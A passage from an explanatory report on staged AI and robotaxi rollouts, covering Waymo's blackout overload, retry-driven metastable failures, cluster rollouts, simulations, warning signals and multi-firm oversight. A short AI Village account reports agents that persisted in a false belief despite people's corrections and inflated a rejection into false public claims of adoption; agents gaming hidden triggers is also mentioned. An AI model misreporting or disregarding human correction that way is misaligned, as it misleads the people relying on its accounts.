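In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals had failed by noon on 20 December, but that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to the support service rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the passenger service at about 5:55 p.m.

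Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

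On the same day, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. That is a good record for the driving software but a poor measure of the harm, because a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then crosses safely still counts as a success.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

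Most of those reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides, but Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and empty cars still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot, in some cases past the same dark signals. Waymo had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because the power cut had also hit its own facilities.

The same shock overloaded a second shared service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

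### Why 500 cars can fail where 50 cope

To see how this kind of overload arises, suppose the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. Each car sends one request every 50 minutes on an ordinary day and one every minute during a power cut.

| Fleet | Requests per minute, ordinary day | Requests per minute, power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 1 | 50 |
| 500 cars | 10 | 500 |

Requests exceed the support staff's capacity only when the fleet is large and a common cause, such as a power cut, means many cars need help at once. The small fleet can go through a power cut without delays, and the large fleet can run for years without them on ordinary days. The average number of requests per car doesn't predict the failure, because it is the same for both fleets.

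When a power cut affects 500 cars, the staff, who can answer 100 requests a minute, fall behind by 400 in the first minute. The queue eventually levels off because a car waiting at a junction doesn't reach the next one and make another request. Each car then gets an answer once every five minutes, driving for one minute and waiting for four, so about 400 cars are standing still at any moment.

In a fleet of N cars, each wait lasts N/100 − 1 minutes if N is more than 100. The wait is one minute with 200 cars, four with 500 and nine with 1,000. Below 100 cars there is almost no wait, so a plot of delay against fleet size during the early stages would be flat.

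Growth can also make a support team look larger than it needs to be. On ordinary days cars mostly ask for help independently, so the random variation in their requests shrinks relative to the average as the fleet grows. A team that averages one request a minute must be able to answer about five to cover almost every minute, while a team that averages 100 needs capacity for only about 130. A manager who staffs for ordinary days will therefore reduce capacity from five times the average to 1.3 times, even though a power cut still multiplies the load by 50.

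Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for the real fleet. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been on duty and assigned only to San Francisco, each would have been responsible for about 12 of the 829 cars. Waymo declined to tell the city the ratio of remote staff to cars.

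### Evidence before the power cut

Unlike the market's reaction in the flash crash, this overload was fairly easy to forecast. A developer who has seen 50 cars go through a power cut knows roughly how often each car requests help, and can multiply that rate by the size of the planned fleet to estimate how many requests the staff will face. The early stages supplied the data for this forecast, but only to someone who counted requests and compared them with staff capacity, because there were no delays yet to detect.

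A more direct warning had come more than six months earlier, when the same hotline failed. On 8 June 2025, the city sent driverless-car companies several messages to avoid an area. SFMTA reports that dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Most of the checks before each expansion of a rollout concern how a car drives, so every car could pass them even if the fleet had outgrown the company's support staff.

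### Inquiries and repairs

At a regulator's conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled during the blackout, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. The company published the figures three weeks later. When city supervisors questioned it again on 2 March, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for its poor communication on the evening of the blackout, but still declined to disclose how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

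Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut and notify all its cars. A Waymo director told the hearing that notified cars no longer need to contact remote staff at each junction (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a better fix than hiring more staff because it reduces requests per car, so it works for a fleet of any size. However, it makes the cars depend on a single message, and a mistake in that message would reach all of them at once.

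New state rules followed on 28 April. Companies must now answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also restrict the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. San Francisco had asked for emergency-planning duties that grow with the fleet, arguing that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles.

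### The case for Waymo's rollout

The power cut is weak evidence against expanding in stages. By the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. The company told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did. This is Waymo's own figure, but a staged rollout is a good way to measure crash risk, because crashes depend mostly on how one car drives. If Waymo had waited until it could rule out trouble in every city-wide emergency, more people would probably have been hurt in ordinary crashes.

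The most important parts of the rollout were also reversible. Waymo suspended the service within an hour of the surge, resumed it the next day in most areas, and could fix the fault by changing a procedure. Regulators can also reverse a single part of the expansion. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, but the company could still operate on other streets.

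A harder problem is that the next shock to hit many cars at once may not resemble the last. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. An alert for dark traffic signals did not help when some of the cars ran out of power and blocked the road until tow trucks took them away.

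Waymo handled a storm on 18 November somewhat better. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Running fewer cars is a crude defence, but it works against shocks that nobody has planned for in detail.

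### Wuhan: losing contact with the whole fleet

A more complete loss of support seems to have caused a similar stoppage in China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, but nobody was hurt. One passenger's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

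Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor, who thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the cars then followed a safety rule that made them stop where they were. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause when it restarted part of the service in August, mostly in outer districts.

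If this explanation is right, more remote staff would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. Stopping is usually reasonable for one car that needs help on a quiet street, but the same safety rule creates a hazard when a hundred cars follow it at once on a city's main roads. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to stay safe using its own systems when remote help fails.

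### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some overloads continue after the original problem has ended. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of driverless-car law, suggests how this could happen to a robotaxi fleet. He notes that some of the stalled Waymos were blocking other Waymos. A blocked car may then need help as well, so each delay can create new requests. It is unclear how much this contributed to the overload in San Francisco, because the traffic signals stayed dark for much of the evening and would have kept the requests coming anyway.

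Computer services provide clearer examples. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger is gone. The loop usually comes from retries. When an answer is late, a program sends its request again, which adds to the load that delayed the answer.

Charapko (2024), one of Bronson's co-authors, illustrates this with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A short spike takes the load above 1,000, and answers start to arrive too late. If programs resend every failed request once, the normal 750 requests become 1,500, so the service stays overloaded after the spike ends. It recovers only if the normal load falls below 500, because twice that load is within its capacity. When the normal load is between 500 and 1,000, the service can be healthy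 or stuck, depending on whether it was overloaded earlier.

In a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop, not the trigger, as the root cause. Many triggers can lead to the same stuck state, so removing one leaves the service vulnerable to the rest. Like the selling rules in a calm market, the loop does not appear in a rollout's measurements until a trigger occurs.

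### A five-hour database outage

Amazon's public account of a DynamoDB failure on 20 September 2015 describes such a loop step by step. DynamoDB is a database that many other companies' services depend on, and it spreads its data over many storage servers. Each server regularly requests a list of the pieces of data it is responsible for from a central directory. If the reply takes too long, the server stops serving customers and sends the request again.

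In the months before the outage, customers quickly adopted a new feature that gave them extra ways to search their data. This made the directory's responses longer, and some took almost as long to prepare as the servers' time limit allowed. Amazon was not monitoring the size of the responses closely enough to notice.

At 2:19 a.m. a brief network fault disconnected some of the storage servers. When the connection returned, they all requested their assignments from the directory at once. The directory responded too slowly to meet the time limit, so the servers withdrew from service and retried. Servers unaffected by the fault also got no response in time when they made their routine checks, and they withdrew too. By 2:37 a.m. about 55 per cent of customers' requests were failing.

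The engineers tried to add capacity to the directory, but it was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 a.m. they paused the servers' requests to it, which reduced the load enough for them to add capacity and then resume the requests. By 7:10 a.m. the database was working for most customers. The network fault had ended almost immediately, but it caused nearly five hours of disruption.

The feature's gradual adoption resembled a staged rollout in which every stage went well. Each new customer made the directory slightly slower, but none did any harm alone. The database became vulnerable at some point during those months, but customers noticed nothing until the network fault.

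### Agents that retry

AI agents can strengthen this loop because persistence is part of what makes them useful. Suppose that in Charapko's example ordinary users give up after one failure, while agents make three attempts at each request. If agents send a share p of the normal requests, the load during an overload is

750 × (1 + 2p).

The service recovers from a spike by itself only if this stays below 1,000, which requires p to be below about 17 per cent. A rollout with stages at 1, 5 and 25 per cent would cross this threshold in its third stage, but nothing would look different until a spike occurred.

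Retries at several levels can lower the threshold much further. If an agent tries a step three times, the tool it calls makes three attempts each time, and the networking software under the tool makes three attempts for each of those, one failed step sends 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 26 gives a threshold of about 1.3 per cent. This is a bad case, because the calculation assumes that every request fails during the overload and that the extra attempts follow quickly.

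Agents may also respond to failure in ways that a simple retry limit doesn't cover, such as rewording the request, switching to another tool or restarting the whole task. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts trouble when companies let agents repair their computer systems without approval. The agents could make an outage worse by repeatedly trying repairs that fail, and engineers might have to deal with them as well as the original fault. The predicted loop is the same one that kept DynamoDB down.

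Engineers already have good ways to control ordinary retries. A program can wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random, so that thousands of copies don't retry at once. It can also stop trying when most of its recent requests have failed. For agents, the limit on retries has to cover all the levels together and count a reworded request as another attempt.

A developer can also look for the threshold before the rollout reaches it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. To make such a prediction, the developer needs to know the service's capacity and how the agents behave after a failure. The developer can measure both at a small exposure share, then check the prediction with a stress test at full load.

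## Rollout designs meant to expose interaction failures earlier

Staged rollouts usually spread new agents thinly, so the most direct way to expose interaction failures earlier is to put the agents close together. A developer can do this in a real community, a simulation or a joint test with other firms.

### Filling one community first

A concentrated rollout gives the new system to everyone in one city, firm or online community before anyone else gets it. Only a small share of all users has the system, but agents within that group interact with one another almost as often as they would at full deployment.

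In the worked outbreak, R = 10p, so scattering agents over 1 per cent of the population gives an R of 0.1. If the developer instead picks a cluster that makes up 1 per cent of the population and whose members have 70 per cent of their contacts with one another, 35 of an affected agent's 50 contacts are with susceptible agents. The behaviour spreads through each of these contacts with probability 0.2, so R is 35 × 0.2 = 7. R would exceed 1 even in a much looser cluster, as long as members had more than 10 per cent of their contacts with one another. The developer can estimate R at full deployment by dividing the cluster's R by the share of contacts inside it, which gives 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 in this example.

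Starting a rollout in one cluster puts that cluster at much greater risk than a scattered rollout would. In a population of a million agents, a seed in the scattered stage leads to 1.1 cases on average, while a seed in the cluster would probably reach more than 99 per cent of its 10,000 members. But a scattered rollout could have its first large outbreak at 25 per cent exposure, when the behaviour could reach more than 220,000 agents. The people in the cluster take on a risk mostly for the benefit of others, which is a good reason to ask for their agreement and to raise exposure inside the cluster in steps.

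Like Airbnb's fee experiment, this design treats everyone in a cluster alike. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposed the method for social networks. Suppose a developer wants to observe a person when they and all 20 of their contacts have the new version. If 10 per cent of people are assigned the new version individually, the chance is 0.1²¹, which is effectively zero. If whole clusters are assigned instead, and the person and all the contacts belong to just two clusters, the chance is 0.1², or one in 100. Ugander and colleagues proved that good clusters can make estimates of the full effect exponentially less noisy.

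Both Meta and LinkedIn have used versions of this cluster-based design, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). It works well only if clusters have many links inside and few between them, which is difficult to achieve in practice. People in the same cluster also tend to be alike, as *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024) notes, so clusters provide less information than their size suggests. If outcomes within clusters of 1,000 people have a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,000 people in ten clusters provide about as much information as 910 independent people.

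If a developer fills clusters completely and every participant has the same version as all their contacts, the developer can't separate the effect of a person's own version from the effect of their contacts' versions (*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, 2020). A saturation design avoids this by varying the share of participants who get the new version from cluster to cluster. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) treats ordinary random assignment and all-or-nothing clusters as the two extremes of this design.

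Saturation designs are particularly useful for finding thresholds. In the worked outbreak, R inside a cluster is 7 times the local exposure share. Clusters at 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent would have R values of 0.35, 0.7, 1.4 and 3.5, so large outbreaks would be possible only in the last two. The developer would learn that the local threshold lies between 10 and 20 per cent without fully exposing any cluster. The clusters would also all run in the same week, which removes the day-to-day drift that distorts forecasts from successive stages.

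Waymo's city-by-city expansion was a concentrated rollout. Its cars probably wouldn't have honked at one another if the company had spread them over fifty cities. Similarly, a vendor releasing pricing software to 10 per cent of petrol stations could cover both stations in one in ten two-station towns if it assigned the software by town, compared with one in 100 if it chose stations at random. It would still have to wait about a year for margins to rise.

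A rollout to one cluster, such as a city, can't reveal a failure that spreads through something the whole population shares. Filling one city with portfolio agents would barely move share prices, because investors everywhere trade in the same market. The city may also have unusually honest sellers, or unusually few of the highly connected agents that spread a behaviour fastest. Testing one city at a time also doesn't show whether a support service can help several cities at once.

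### Simulating the assembled system

A simulation can run a dense population of agents without putting the public at risk. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two reports on how far such tests can be trusted. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), recommends four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra safeguards, and full deployment with monitoring. Conflicting results between stages are a reason to investigate before continuing.

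Testers can change a simulation in ways that would be dangerous in public, such as adding agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, cutting off communication, or inserting a faulty agent. Reid and colleagues stress that the agents must have the same models, instructions and tools as in deployment, since even a small change in wording can alter what a group does. They call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment, but warn that its results may not carry over, partly because simulated agents often have fewer tools, tidier information and less time to adapt to one another than deployed agents. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because a complex simulation can look realistic in general and still be hard to match to a particular market.

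To allow for such errors, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a safety factor. If agents fail in 1 per cent of simulated runs and the factor is 5, the developer should expect failures in 5 per cent of real runs. This is sensible for ordinary faults but offers little protection near a threshold. In the worked outbreak, a seed leads to 10 cases on average at 9 per cent exposure but can reach 160,000 agents at 20 per cent. Covering that increase would require a safety factor of 16,000, which no developer would choose. The method also predicts no failures if none occur in simulation, however large the factor.

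The Institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic about current practice. It describes a wide "validity gap" between what developers evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards. Developers have to test the assembled system over many rounds and repeat each test, because the same starting point can lead to different results. The number of possible states also grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Testing one configuration of a thousand agents for 300 steps each, with 20 repetitions, takes 6 million model calls. Most existing tests are therefore small and simplified. Simulating large groups from measured probabilities, as in the naming-game studies, takes less computation but only works for tasks with few possible situations.

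AI Village, a long-running public experiment, shows that running agents as a group can reveal interaction failures. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, running OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Reid and colleagues recount that the agents then took the file as evidence that the list was real and spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

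Some of the Village's errors also took a whole campaign to develop. The agents offered a tool for checking benefit eligibility to the charity Heifer International and received a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded it as a sign of interest, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A test of one exchange would have caught little of this. However, Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it.

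Load tests are narrower than simulations and easier to trust. They send a service as many requests as full deployment would produce and measure whether it keeps up. A robotaxi company could use one to check whether its support service would handle the requests its cars send during a power cut. The test needs a good estimate of how often cars will need help, but no model of how rivals, sellers or investors will respond, which is where simulations are least reliable.

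### Joint tests between firms

A developer that simulates other firms' agents has to guess how those firms built them. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms in the same marketplace share a test environment, where each firm enters its real agent and all of them see the results. A marketplace could admit only firms that take part. Without a shared environment, a developer can test its agent against copies of itself or invented opponents. This is a weaker test because agents can behave differently with different opponents, as the pricing experiments showed.

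Evidence that joint tests prevent failures is still thin, because the shared environments are only now being built. Some evidence suggests that competitors will cooperate if they can keep their data private. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Fraud harms all the banks, but sellers benefit when their agents produce high prices, so someone else would have to check the results of a joint pricing test.

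Joint tests also go out of date quickly. Ten firms' agents form 45 pairs, and each time one firm updates its agent, nine of those pairs need retesting. If every firm updates monthly, testing after each update takes 90 pair tests a month, not counting groups of three. Dishonest sellers will not reveal their tricks to testers, so joint tests need people who play the attacker.

### Signs that a threshold is near

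An early-warning signal is a statistical change that precedes an abrupt shift. The best-known signals come from critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a threshold. Ecologists have used these signals to look for approaching collapses in lakes and animal populations. The signals are attractive for rollouts because they don't require a detailed model of the system.

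The signals follow from the loop gain κ. If each round's price move equals κ times the previous move plus a new random disturbance, the correlation between consecutive moves is κ, and the variance of the moves is 1/(1 − κ²) times what it would be without feedback. The table uses the earlier invented case, in which κ = 5p.

| Share of the market, p | Correlation between successive moves | Variance compared with no agents |
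|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 19% | 0.95 | 10.3 |

The correlation rises steadily, so it would be a useful guide if the developer could measure it precisely. The variance hardly changes until the agents' share is close to the 20 per cent threshold.

These signals have sometimes worked. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a whole-lake experiment in Wisconsin in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually changed the fish population until the food web shifted. Variance and correlation rose before the shift. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports tests on a laboratory device in which heating sets off strong sound waves. The signals gave no false warnings when conditions stayed constant, but the warning time shrank as the researchers changed conditions faster.

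Early warning signals have performed much worse outside controlled experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested many indicators on long records of plankton from nine lakes. Most did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92 per cent of approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms on 80 per cent of the records without one. If one rollout in ten were approaching a threshold, a detector with the same accuracy would raise about 81 alarms in 100 rollouts, and only about nine would be genuine.

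Early-warning indicators also did poorly in a recent test on honey bees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five colonies that collapsed from a mite infestation with five that survived. It scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In daily temperature data, variance scored 0.32 and correlation 0.48. A fall in average temperature did better, scoring 0.57 in daily data and 0.66 in readings taken every 20 minutes. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, but simulations supported the result. A year of simulated data gave no lasting signal, and with much longer records the signal took about 1,600 days to become detectable.

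Some of this is a problem of limited data, which a developer with millions of logged interactions might overcome. More data would not fix the other problems:

- Some systems always show the signals without ever going through an abrupt transition, as Jäger and Füllsack (2019) found in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*.
- Some abrupt shifts happen without any slowing down, according to a review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), *Early warning signals*. A sudden outside shock, such as a power cut, can cause one.
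- Before some shifts, variance and correlation fall instead of rising, as Titus and Gelbaum (2019) show in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*.

The theory assumes that conditions change slowly, but a staged rollout that goes from 5 to 25 per cent overnight can cross a threshold at 10 per cent before any warning signs appear. A developer who wants a warning has to raise exposure gradually. The developer can also cause small, harmless disturbances at each stage and measure how long the system takes to recover, which should require less data than waiting for disturbances to occur naturally.

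False alarms matter less if the response is not very disruptive. Delaying the next stage by a week is far less disruptive than draining a lake, so a noisy signal may be worth having as a reason to look more closely. The absence of a signal is a poor reason to proceed, because it is weak evidence that the rollout is safe.

### Limiting what cannot be undone

Caps and circuit breakers don't require anyone to predict the failure. A cap limits how much agents can spend, trade or send in a given time, and a circuit breaker automatically pauses them when some measure passes a threshold, much like a trading halt on a stock exchange.

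The cap has to apply to the whole population of agents. Suppose each agent may commit up to $200 a day and the developer takes three days to notice a fault. In that time, 10,000 agents could commit up to $6 million, and 100,000 agents could commit up to $60 million. A combined cap of $500,000 a day would limit the total to $1.5 million in either case. But with 100,000 agents, that cap leaves an average of only $5 a day per agent, which would block many ordinary purchases. The developer would have to raise the cap as the rollout grows, accepting a larger possible loss each time.

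Rollback works best inside one organisation. A firm can restore its own files, cancel a draft order or withdraw an agent's permissions. Once an action reaches another organisation, the firm needs that organisation's cooperation, or a court, to undo it. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility". A supplier that accepts an order may ship the goods, turn away other customers and hire subcontractors before anyone questions the order. Data leaks are harder to reverse, because the recipient can copy the data and the sender can't check whether every copy is gone. A false claim may also spread to other firms' agents, which the first firm can't roll back.

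In an example from the 2026 report, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000. It lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. The company's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest rechecking the agent's authority at the moment of purchase and adding a clearance period during which either side can cancel.

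A clearance period helps only if it is longer than the time needed to notice the fault. If purchases become final after four days and the developer notices within three, it can cancel all of them. If it takes five days, the purchases from the first day are already final. The delay also forces sellers to hold stock for orders that may be cancelled, and it does nothing for leaked data. For actions that can't be reversed, having a person approve them beforehand is a better safeguard, but people can review only so many requests. If a rollout multiplies the requests by 100, either the rollout will slow down or reviewers will approve requests without properly checking them.

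Pausing agents can also cause harm, as when robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic. Developers should therefore test pauses and rollbacks during an early stage of the rollout, including what happens to agents' half-finished work.

### When several firms roll out at once

All of these designs assume that the developer knows p and can change it, but a developer usually controls only its own contribution to p. If ten firms each move a different 5 per cent of a market's participants to agents, half of the participants will have moved.

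Suppose all ten firms use agents that are susceptible to the same behaviour, and R = 10p as before. Each firm looks only at its own 5 per cent share, calculates an R of 0.5 and concludes that outbreaks will die out. But their combined share is 50 per cent, so the true R is 5. R would have reached the threshold of 1 much earlier, when each firm had moved 1 per cent of the market and still thought of its rollout as a cautious first stage.

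A firm can't detect the problem by comparing its treated and control groups, because both groups deal with the other nine firms' agents. Rolling back alone won't fix it either. If one firm rolls back completely, p falls from 50 to 45 per cent and R from 5 to 4.5. Nine of the ten would have to withdraw to bring R below 1, and each has a reason to wait for the others. The firms could agree to raise their shares one at a time, but they would have to tell competitors when they plan to release their products.

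### Who can see the total and who can act

Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers in a marketplace do. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority.

| Tier | Who can observe all the agents | Who can stop a failure |
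|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation that runs them | The same organisation |
| Federated | The marketplace or other shared body, if members must provide data | The shared body can slow or suspend agents; each member controls its own |
| Open | Nobody by default | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |

A staged rollout is easiest to interpret in the singular tier, where the developer can observe both sides of each interaction. In the federated tier, a marketplace could add up every firm's share, look for prices that move together, and limit all agents at once. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. In the open tier, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business to try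 to stop such a failure.

Existing oversight mostly focuses on individual firms. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the main regulations and standards make developers and deployers primarily responsible for monitoring their systems, while the bodies that track incidents across the industry rely mostly on media reports and public disclosures. These sources record harms after the fact and reveal little about how close a market is to a threshold.

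European law has a similar gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that firms can largely meet the EU AI Act's duty to update risk assessments through periodic reports, and proposes giving regulators an ongoing view of how agents behave. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act's rule on human oversight was written for a fairly bounded system and is hard to apply to a chain of agents whose intermediate results no person sees. A draft international guide to human oversight doesn't treat such combined systems as a unit either.

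Proposals for wider monitoring are still at the research stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes monitoring of the whole AI "ecosystem", but warns that determined actors can evade most methods and that large gaps remain in implementing them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) shows that public data already allow some measurement. It analysed 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents, and it calls for a framework to monitor risks that agents pose to the financial system as a whole. Published tools show what agents could do, but not how many agents are doing it. In one industry, California already goes further than these proposals because it can limit robotaxi fleets.

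A regulator could estimate p without inspecting every agent if firms reported how many agents they run, in which markets and on which models. The regulator could then add up the figures and publish the totals, so that ten firms at 1 per cent each would know the market had reached 10 per cent. The totals would still leave out agents that people run on their own computers, which no firm can count.
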